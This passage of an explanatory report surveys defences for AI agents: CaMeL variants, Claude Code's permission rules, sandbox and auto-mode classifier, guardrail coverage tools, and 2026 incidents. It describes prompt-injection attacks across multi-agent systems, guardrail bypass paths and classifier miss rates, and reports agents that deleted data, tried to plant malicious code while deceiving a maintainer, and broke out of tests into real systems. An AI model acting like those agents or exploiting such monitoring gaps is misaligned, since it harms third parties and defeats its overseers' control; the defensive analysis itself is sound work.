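CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 existing AgentDojo policies. Most of the others depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a shared file. CaMeLoT treats any value whose origin it cannot determine as untrusted, and also analyzes paths through loops that the program may never take. Both choices are safe but can block harmless plans. One example in the paper is a plan to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. CaMeLoT rejects the plan before the first call because the rule requires a trusted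 recipient. To repair the plan, the privileged model would need a trusted source for the address.

### Several agents that each run CaMeL

Companies often split a task between a coordinating agent and several specialised ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues found in tests that such a system is not safe even if every agent runs CaMeL.

In their experiment, a user asked the agents to summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent obtained a summary of the applications and included it in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan. All three agents had followed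 CaMeL's rules, but text that one agent treated as untrusted became trusted when it was passed to the next.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends to another into two parts. The first is an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads. The second contains values from tools, such as a summary. The privileged model cannot read these values, but the program it writes can retrieve and use them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and the values keep their labels when they move between agents.

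The researchers also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with Multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents exploited the same weakness as in the job application experiment. Most of the 12.9% comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without a defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still work on it. On AssetOpsBench, Multi-CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than separate CaMeL agents did.

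Multi-CaMeL has the same problem with skipped steps as CaMeL, so its interpreter could sometimes treat an untrusted value as trusted. The design also assumes that every agent takes requests from a single superior. Agents that share a memory or send each other messages freely would need further rules.

### Taking the security decisions away from the model

CaMeL relies on a model to write a good program, which small models often fail to do. CapLite, by Xu and colleagues, asks less of the model and leaves every security decision to ordinary code. It handles a request as follows:

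1. The code sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something, based on verbs such as "get" or "send" in their names and descriptions. It blocks tools that it cannot classify.
2. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists the changes it wants to make. It cannot add to this list later.
3. The model looks up information with the read-only tools and may decide on each step as it goes.
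4. The code extracts possible values for any missing details, and the model picks from them.
5. Before each change, the code checks that every recipient, amount, account or file appears word for word in the user's request.

In the third step, the agent can adapt its searches to what it finds, which gives it some of the flexibility that CaMeL lacks. The last step is stricter than CaMeL. In the example with Bob, the request contains neither his address nor the title of the document, so CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm them. The tests counted every such question as a failure, although a real user could answer it.

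None of the 13,935 attacks on CapLite succeeded. With CapLite, the 15 models completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, about the same as with CaMeL (27.2%) but far fewer than without a defence (50.2%). CapLite used 17,100 tokens per run, less than a fifth as many as CaMeL. The researchers tested their own system, but they included attacks written specifically against it, which also failed.

The attack count leaves out one of AgentDojo's goals, in which the attacker only wants the agent's final answer to contain a certain sentence. CapLite does not protect against this. It also does not control what the agent writes in the body of an email, so an injection could still put false information into an email to the person the user named.

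## Approval prompts, sandboxes and automatic approval in Claude Code

CaMeL needs a complete plan before the agent reads any data. That hardly suits programming, where the result of one test often determines what to change next. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the model decide each step as it goes. It runs on the user's computer, where it can edit files and run commands with the user's access. Its layers of checks are permission rules, the user's own scripts, approval prompts, a sandbox, and a classifier that can approve actions in the user's place.

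### The order of decisions

A permission rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern for its input. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` names Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, and covers commands that run a JavaScript project's tests. An allow rule lets a matching command run without a prompt, an ask rule makes Claude Code ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules take priority over ask rules, and ask rules over allow rules, however specific each is. If a user denies all commands for a cloud service, an allow rule for one of those commands has no effect.

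Users can also write hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs before or after a tool call. A hook that runs before the call can inspect the whole command, then block it, force an approval prompt or skip the prompt. A hook that runs after the call can attach a note to the result, and the classifier then takes the note into account.

When the model proposes a command, Claude Code broadly does the following:

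1. It runs the user's hooks, any of which can block the command.
2. It checks the deny rules. A match blocks the command even if a hook approved it.
3. It checks the ask rules. A match leads to a prompt, again even if a hook approved the command.
4. It checks the allow rules. A match lets the command run.
5. It lets through commands that only read, such as one that lists files. In auto mode, it also lets through most edits to files in the project folder.
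6. In Manual mode, it asks the user about everything else. In auto mode, the classifier decides.

If the sandbox is on, it limits what the command can reach while it runs, whoever approved it.

Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a project's file of standing instructions, don't change what these rules allow. But a deny rule for a shell command matches the command's text, and Anthropic warns that it is not a security boundary around the program itself. On accounts not managed by an organisation, an extension the user installs can also override deny rules.

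### What the sandbox limits

A single shell command can start many other programs, and permission rules don't inspect what those programs do. The sandbox uses operating system features to limit all of them. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a command can by default read most of the computer but can change files only in the project folder and, in the current version, a temporary folder. It can connect only to approved internet domains, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks each connection.

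Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent under an attacker's control could send out the user's login keys. Without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file tools follow the permission rules instead, while hooks and MCP servers on the user's computer run with the user's full access. According to Anthropic, the sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has changed a setting. Another setting stops the agent from retrying a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside.

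Users can set Claude Code to run most sandboxed commands without a prompt. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in its internal use, but it did not give a sample size or explain how it measured the reduction. A large reduction is plausible because this setting is designed to remove most prompts for shell commands. The figure does not measure how much damage the sandbox prevented.

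### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the classifier as a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps injected text away from it. But this also gives the classifier less information. For example, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

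The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same information again and generates reasoning before giving a decision. A separate detector screens tool results for prompt injections and adds a warning for the agent when it finds something suspicious.

The default rules block actions such as sending sensitive data outside the project, deploying software to customers or destroying files that existed before the session. The user can approve some of these by naming the exact action and its target. "You can force-push" is too vague, for example, because the user hasn't named the branch the agent may overwrite.

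When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user for approval. Unlike the sandbox, the classifier fails closed, meaning that Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict (Anthropic).

### Running tests and deleting a branch

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and tidy up the project. The agent proposes two commands, `npm test` and `git push origin --delete old-login`. The second deletes a branch (a separate line of work on the code) from the team's shared server.

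| Setup | Run the tests | Delete the remote branch |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, no rules | Prompt | Prompt |
| Manual mode, allow rule for `npm test`, ask rule for `git push` | Runs | Prompt |
| Manual mode, deny rule for `git push` | Prompt | Blocked |
| Sandbox with automatic approval | Runs within the sandbox's limits | Can run without a prompt if the server's domain is approved |
| Auto mode, no rules or sandbox | The classifier should allow it | The classifier should block it unless the user named the branch |

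The sandbox is well suited to the first command. Tests run whatever code is in the project, including code the agent has just written, so it is hard to tell from the command's text what will happen. The sandbox limits the damage even if nobody predicted it.

The second command acts on another computer. The sandbox can block the connection, but once the user has approved the server's domain, it cannot distinguish a routine upload from a deletion. The developer needs a rule, a person or the classifier to tell them apart.

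### How often users approve prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post gives the number of prompts or users.

Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts pay less attention to each one. Its *How we contain Claude across products* says the problem appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The approval rate alone can't establish fatigue, because most commands are harmless. If 97 of 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97.

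Other behaviour does suggest that users find the prompts a burden. Anthropic found that 62% of users had run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They seem to think harder about plans, although they may reject one because they prefer a different solution rather than because it is dangerous.

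Experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This can work if they notice a problem in time, but it gives little protection against a single command that does immediate damage.

### A test of human reviewers

To test the reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research company for a coding study. They knew it was a study, but Anthropic did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

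| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why they missed about 83% near the start.

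A second check by a person would have added very little here. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so letting either the person or the classifier block a command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The test probably underestimates how careful developers are with their own work, because the participants used an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used, so the 1,053 trials may cover only a few kinds of danger. It also reports no false-block rate for either side in this test, and it has an interest in showing that its product beats manual review. But the true figure could be much higher than 13.6% and these prompts would still not be a strong check.

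Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because the post doesn't give the number of sessions, and people who choose manual approval may be working on riskier tasks. The rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

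A person can still be a good check on a few important decisions that they understand. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who carefully review every action, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read a shell command, but Claude Cowork is for general office work, so Anthropic decided not to rely on its users' ability to judge commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folder the user has selected and whatever else the user connects.

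### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic's March post gives the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

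The second stage makes auto mode practical by removing about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Even at a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 100 calls has about a one in three chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. The agent can usually continue after a false block.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use because it comes from real mistakes by the agent. It is also the least certain because it is based on only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

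In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. The same kind of judgement caused problems in the airline's gates, where a model had to determine whether the customer had confirmed a change. Anthropic tried to fix the problem with better prompts but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

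These figures are for the March version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since then, the default has changed to Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

### Tests by outside organisations

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to attack the classifier by inserting artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic improved the classifier using some of the successful attacks. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement will carry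 over to new ones, because the 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had worked on.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test had 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times, and both agents used the same browser tools.

| Agent and setting | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks off (average) | 0.09% |
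| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, but the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, so the classifier had hardly anything left to stop. Codex's Auto-review made a much larger difference, preventing about 70% of the attacks that succeeded with Full Access. The test therefore measures the models more than the two approval systems. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

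The zero also doesn't mean that auto mode is immune to prompt injection, because Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. On a benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

Auto mode did far worse in a test with 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing software and servers. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises the test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, in part because it approves file edits in the project folder without sending them to the classifier. Deliberately ambiguous requests are harder than the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, and neither the 81% nor Anthropic's 11% is a general miss rate. But Anthropic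 also found the classifier weakest on unclear requests, so the two sources agree on the main problem.

### Rules in other agents

Other agents use similar layers but may apply them in a different order. According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and only then considers asking the user. Suppose a team allows all git commands but wants a prompt before every push. Claude Code would prompt the user because the ask rule takes priority, but Docker's agent would match the broad allow rule first and run the push. A team that copies its rules from one agent to the other could lose a check without noticing.

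CodeBuddy, another coding agent, runs hooks before it checks its deny rules, according to its *Permission Rules*. A hook can allow an action directly, so it may be able to override a deny rule, which a Claude Code hook cannot do.

CodeBuddy also distinguishes allow rules by whether they come from a trusted source. Similarly, Claude Code applies the allow rules in a downloaded project only after the user has agreed to trust the folder. Otherwise, whoever wrote the project could give the agent permissions on the user's computer. Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

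### Deleted branches and a deleted home folder

Anthropic's internal record of incidents includes one in which the agent misread an instruction and deleted data. A user asked it to "clean up old branches", and it deleted the branches on the remote server whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic doesn't say how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone recovered them.

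A deny rule covering this command would have blocked it. An ask rule would have let the user stop it, but only if they read the prompt carefully. Anthropic says auto mode would now block the deletion because the request was vague and the action destructive. But the classifier tends to make mistakes in cases like this, by treating a vague request as permission. The sandbox would not have helped if the user had already approved the server.

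Claude Code on the web, which runs the agent on Anthropic's servers, has stronger protection. It keeps the user's real git credentials outside the sandbox. A proxy checks each git request, including whether the agent is pushing only to its assigned branch, and adds the credentials only if the request passes. The proxy should therefore block any attempt to delete another branch, however the agent interpreted the instruction.

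Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* retells another case, in which a developer asked Claude to organise the packages in an old project. Claude proposed a cleanup command, the developer approved it, and the command deleted their entire home folder, including documents and saved passwords. The account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own record. If it is right, the approval prompt appeared as intended but didn't prevent the deletion, because the developer approved a command they had not understood. The sandbox's default limits would have prevented most of the loss, since a command inside it can't delete files elsewhere in the home folder.

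Neither account mentions an instruction that forbade the deletion. In auto mode, such an instruction would have given some protection, because the classifier treats a statement like "don't push" as a reason to block, and the agent cannot lift the ban by deciding that it no longer applies. But the classifier looks for the ban in the conversation each time it checks an action, and in a long session Claude Code may shorten the conversation and remove the message that contained the ban. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any ban that has to last.

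## Measuring which actions reach a check

A deny rule in Claude Code and a gate on the airline's cancellation tool can only check actions that reach them. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) presents a tool that measures which actions reach a guardrail. It compares the guardrail's records with those of the operating system's kernel, the core program that carries out every file access, network connection and program start. A guardrail's coverage is the share of an agent's actions that the guardrail evaluates.

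### Fifteen paths in nine families

A path is a route by which an agent's decision takes effect. Toyoda and colleagues derived 15 paths from how real harnesses work and grouped them into nine families.

| Family | Paths | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| In-process | 2 | The harness acts within its own program, for example by writing a file |
| Spawned processes | 2 | The harness starts another program, which may keep running after the tool call ends |
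| Network egress | 2 | The harness or a program it started opens a connection that is not a tool call |
| Remote tool-server call | 1 | The harness calls a tool over the network |
| Local tool-server call | 2 | The harness calls a tool server on the same computer |
| Nested tool-server call | 1 | A tool calls another tool |
| Delegation | 1 | The agent hands work to another agent |
| Deferred execution | 1 | The harness hands a job to a scheduler or similar service, which runs it later |
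| Non-dispatch channels | 3 | Something happens without a tool call, for example when the harness applies file changes directly from the model's reply |

A call to cancel Sophia Taylor's ticket on the airline's server is a remote tool-server call. If the agent instead runs a script that changes the database, the script is a spawned process and its connection to the database is network egress.

The researchers developed the list with two language models, which proposed paths and reviewed each other's suggestions. Nothing proves that the list is complete. A result such as "13 of 15 paths" does not measure how often agents use each path or how much harm that path can do.

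### Eight places for a check

Toyoda and colleagues assign one of three outcomes to each combination of path and placement. An action is checked if it passes a point where the guardrail makes a decision. It is prevented if something outside the policy stops it, such as a network filter that blocks all direct connections. Otherwise it is bypassed. For some paths, the outcome depends on how a developer connects the parts, so the table counts only the paths that a placement always checks or prevents.

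| Placement | What the check can inspect | Paths checked | Paths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | Contents and headers of each request | 1 | 0 |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | Contents and headers of each request | 1 | 1 |
| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, with direct network access blocked | Contents and headers of each request | 3 | 1 |
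| The harness's own permission chain | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 | 0 |
| Permission chain plus a gateway | Tool name, arguments, session, and the request as sent | 5 | 0 |
| Policy engine inside the harness's program | Argument values | 5 | 0 |
| Kernel | File paths, network addresses and the history of each program | 13 | 0 |

A plain gateway checks one path because it receives only calls to remote servers. The permission chain checks five paths because every tool call, wherever the tool runs, passes through the harness's dispatcher, which hands calls to tools.

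In principle, a check in the kernel could cover 13 paths. It cannot cover a function that only changes the harness's own memory, because the kernel isn't involved in that change. It covers a job handed to a scheduler only if it also monitors the program that eventually runs the job.

Five paths avoid every check placed outside the kernel, one from each of these families: in-process actions, spawned processes, network egress, deferred execution and non-dispatch channels. For example, the harness can check the command that starts a program, but nothing in the harness checks what the program does after the tool call ends.

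Most existing products have narrow coverage. Gateways are the largest group in the classification by Toyoda and colleagues, who place NeMo Guardrails, LlamaFirewall, Progent and CaMeL inside the harness's program and Claude Code's permission modes in the permission chain. They based most of these classifications on documentation rather than tests, and some details are doubtful. For example, according to their table, a policy engine inside the program can inspect only argument values, but Progent's rules also refer to the tool's name.

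### How guardscope measures coverage

The tool works in two stages, a prediction and a test:

1. It analyses the guardrail's source code and predicts which of the 15 paths the guardrail can check.
2. It sets up a harness with the guardrail in one of the eight placements and starts Tracee, a separate program that records kernel events.
3. It tries one action that the policy must deny. The test continues only if the guardrail refuses the action and records the refusal. Otherwise, a guardrail that was still starting up would look as if actions had bypassed it.
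4. It runs a fixed script of 15 actions through the harness. No language model takes part, so every run attempts the same actions.
5. It compares the guardrail's records with Tracee's. If the kernel carried out an action and the guardrail recorded no decision on it, the action bypassed the guardrail. If the guardrail reports a denial, guardscope accepts it only if the kernel's record contains no trace of the action.

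The comparison in the last step is necessary because a guardrail's log is only the guardrail's own record of events. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* for its Agent Governance Toolkit warns that the toolkit's log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

The 15 scripted actions cover only four of the 15 paths. Seven call remote or local tool servers. The other eight bypass those servers and use the network, start programs, write files or read credentials.

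### What the guardrails checked

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight placements with the Pi harness. They tested a second harness, OpenClaw, only with the plain gateway, and the two harnesses gave identical counts there. The gateway was the policy engine from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of tools for enforcing rules on agents. They used ActPlane, a research system, in the kernel.

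| Placement | Tool calls (7) | Direct network actions (2) | Other direct actions (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers | Only remote calls checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | Only remote calls checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, with direct network access blocked | All checked | Prevented | Bypassed |
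| Permission chain, with or without a gateway | All checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| Policy engine inside the harness's program | All checked | Bypassed | Bypassed |
| ActPlane in the kernel | All bypassed | 1 checked, 1 bypassed | All checked |

The researchers also ran agentgateway, an open-source proxy, in the plain gateway position, which confirmed its classification there. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *agentgateway Joins AAIF as an Open Gateway for Agentic AI Infrastructure*, it handles tool calls, messages between agents and requests to models.

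Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes a policy engine that "intercepts every agent's action before execution". When Toyoda and colleagues tested the toolkit as a gateway, it checked at most seven of the 15 actions, and only after they had routed every tool server through it. Microsoft's claim therefore holds only for actions that pass through the toolkit. Developers can also build the toolkit into an agent's framework, which the researchers did not test. That would put it inside the harness, where, by their analysis, a check covers five paths.

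Microsoft describes the toolkit more carefully on its limitations page than in its announcement, calling it application-layer middleware rather than kernel isolation and recommending containers and network rules to catch escape attempts. It also warns that the toolkit allows everything if a developer forgets to load a policy, though the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". The trial denial in guardscope would expose this mistake, and a developer could run the same test before deploying any guardrail.

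ActPlane checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues explain that a kernel guardrail covers a channel only if it has a hook there, a point in the kernel where its code runs when a certain event occurs. ActPlane had no hook that covered the tool calls, and it missed the network action because of a documented gap. The researchers say the tests confirmed their predictions for every placement, but this is generous in ActPlane's case, since they predicted that a guardrail in the kernel would check tool calls. The figure of 13 paths is an upper limit for a system with every necessary hook, and nobody has shown that such a system exists.

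The harness's checks mostly covered the actions that ActPlane missed, and vice versa. Between them they would have checked 14 of the 15, although nobody ran them together. That number depends on the script. ActPlane's hooks would add little for an agent that does nearly all its work through tool calls, but much more for a coding agent that mostly runs programs.

The results for the other 11 paths rest entirely on the researchers' analysis. All of the results measure only coverage. An action counts as "checked" if the guardrail had a chance to decide on it, even if it decided wrongly. A gateway that approved the cancellation of Taylor's ticket would score as well as one that refused it. ActPlane denied one action in the test, which is too few to judge how well it enforces a policy.

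### Adding a gateway to the harness's checks

In the tests, adding the gateway left the same eight actions unchecked. Every tool call that reaches the gateway has already passed through the harness's dispatcher, so the permission chain has already checked it. An action that avoids the dispatcher, such as a direct connection to a database, usually avoids the gateway too.

The gateway adds information because it can inspect the request exactly as it was sent, while the harness has the context of the session in which the agent made the call. A gateway can also serve as a backup if someone misconfigures the harness. To reach more actions, the developer needs another measure, such as blocking direct network access, which stopped both network actions in the tests without any policy decision.

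The general claim that a gateway adds no coverage may be slightly too strong. Toyoda and colleagues find that a gateway alone can check some nested tool calls and some requests that are not tool calls, depending on how the developer sets it up. Their table lists both as bypassed once the harness's permission chain is added, but adding that chain should not reduce what the gateway can check.

### Why wider coverage comes with less meaning

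When the agent cancels Taylor's ticket, a gateway receives the tool's name and the reservation number. The kernel handles the same call as data that a program sends to the airline's server, so the cancellation looks much like a harmless request to look up her booking. Kernel records also include programs unrelated to the agent, and a kernel-level guardrail has to run on the same machine as the agent. ActPlane failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

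In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of the lost meaning with rules that connect several kernel events. One rule stops an agent from committing code (saving a version of it) unless the project's tests have passed since the last edit. ActPlane can also track where information may have gone. A program that reads a file of passwords gets a label, which spreads to the files it writes and the programs it starts. A rule can then forbid any program with that label from connecting to the network.

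The people who write such rules still need to know the project. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 policies in the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Only 45% concerned kernel events or their order. Another 38% depended on file contents, and the rest on matters such as how the agent explains its work. Of the policies that a program could check, 74% left something unspecified, such as which command runs the tests. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write rules for itself, but the agent can only add restrictions and cannot weaken rules loaded before it started.

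The researchers compared ActPlane with three systems that check tool calls, using 190 scripted coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. The other three detected 34–40% and caught almost none of the violations hidden inside a harmless-looking program. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 24% of the permitted sessions, mostly because some of its rules were too broad, while the other three interfered with 32–37%.

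Guardscope's analysis counts a program that an agent starts as checked once the harness has approved the command. This is generous, because the violations in the coding sessions often happened after approval.

A kernel normally refuses an operation with only an error code, which doesn't identify the rule the agent broke. When ActPlane added the reason, the agent then complied in 98% of the cases ActPlane had detected, compared with 31% when it received only a generic refusal. ActPlane slowed recorded agent work by 1.9% and a much heavier job, building the Linux kernel, by up to 8.4%.

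Zheng and colleagues also tested ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that ask an agent to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent did so in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), but its rules also fired on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. In the 28 unsafe cases it missed, the harm was in a message, a file's contents, or a change inside another service, such as a database. ActPlane is guaranteed only to check every event that reaches one of its hooks, and changes inside other services can happen without reaching one. This is the same kind of gap that guardscope found with tool calls.

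The timing of a kernel check matters too. ActPlane can block an operation before it happens or kill the program afterwards, which can be too late if a single operation does the damage. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane using tracepoints. According to its developers, blocking uses a different kernel mechanism, so the test did not cover it.

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a case in which a tool that was supposed to check a code change also deleted a system file. The tool call and its output looked normal, so two defences that inspect only these allowed the call. A third defence detected the deletion and killed the program, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion before it took effect, and the agent still finished its task.

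AgentBouncer combines the kernel's wide view with the harness's knowledge of the task:

1. Before a tool runs, the harness tells AgentBouncer which tool it is, what the user asked for and why the agent chose it.
2. AgentBouncer intercepts the tool's system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, before the kernel carries them out. Network requests go through a proxy.
3. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle the routine cases.
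4. For the rest, a language model judges whether the operation is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary an operation seems, the more certain the model has to be that it is safe.
5. A refused operation fails with a permission error, and the agent receives an explanation.

Joos and Pradel tested this with 340 attacks on a coding agent. AgentBouncer reduced the share that succeeded from 99.4% to 10.6%. The rate without a defence was so high partly because many attacks hid the harmful step in a tool or script, where the agent's model had no chance to refuse it. When there was no attack, the agent completed about as many tasks with AgentBouncer as without it (72.9% compared with 71.5%), and only 0.25% of its harmless tool calls failed. Tasks took 47 seconds longer on average, which matters little for a long programming job but would be a nuisance in a conversation with a customer.

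The developers ran these tests themselves, and 36 attacks still got through. Because a language model makes the difficult decisions, AgentBouncer also has the weaknesses of other LLM judges. It uses the agent's own explanation as an input, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from Claude Code's classifier. It also depends on the harness to report correctly which tool is running and why.

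## Agents that acted beyond their authority in tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents in their security tests had acted against real people and companies. The testers had given the agents tasks in simulated networks, and the agents went beyond those tasks. Each time, at least one control outside the model was missing, misconfigured or switched off.

### The AISI runs

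The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new models could do in a cyberattack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a challenge in a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI compared two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour in public products.

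Agents took 19 actions outside the task across 10 of the runs (8%), all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test.

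On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general, and nothing compared the agents' actions with their task during the runs.

No agent escaped its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The agents could exceed their authority (what the testers meant them to do) without defeating any security control, because their access (what they could technically do) was wider. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure and distinguishes it from a containment failure, in which an agent does defeat a security control. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a containment failure because the OpenAI agents responsible got around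 the controls that isolated their test in July 2026.

The sources differ on what AISI's agents had been told. AISI says it did not specifically tell them to stay off the open internet or avoid deceiving people, because earlier models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend) had not clearly needed such instructions. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested* reports OpenAI as saying that both of its agent's actions used the internet in ways the prompt forbade. Both accounts could be true if the prompt set some limits on internet use but didn't rule out everything the agents did, and in any case nothing outside the model enforced the prompt.

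The task itself may have contributed, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but agents also exceeded their authority in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

### The Gemini test

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May 2026. Irregular, which tests models for several AI developers, had asked it to retrieve information from a fictional company in a simulated environment. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model had internet access that Irregular had not intended, and that the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Gemini stopped once it recognised that it had reached real companies.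 Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains the fault, which also affected tests of other developers' models. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company, but this time it missed a little-known website. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses where it should find the target. The models stayed inside the simulation in nearly all runs, but in a handful, usually after hundreds of steps, a model targeted the real website instead.

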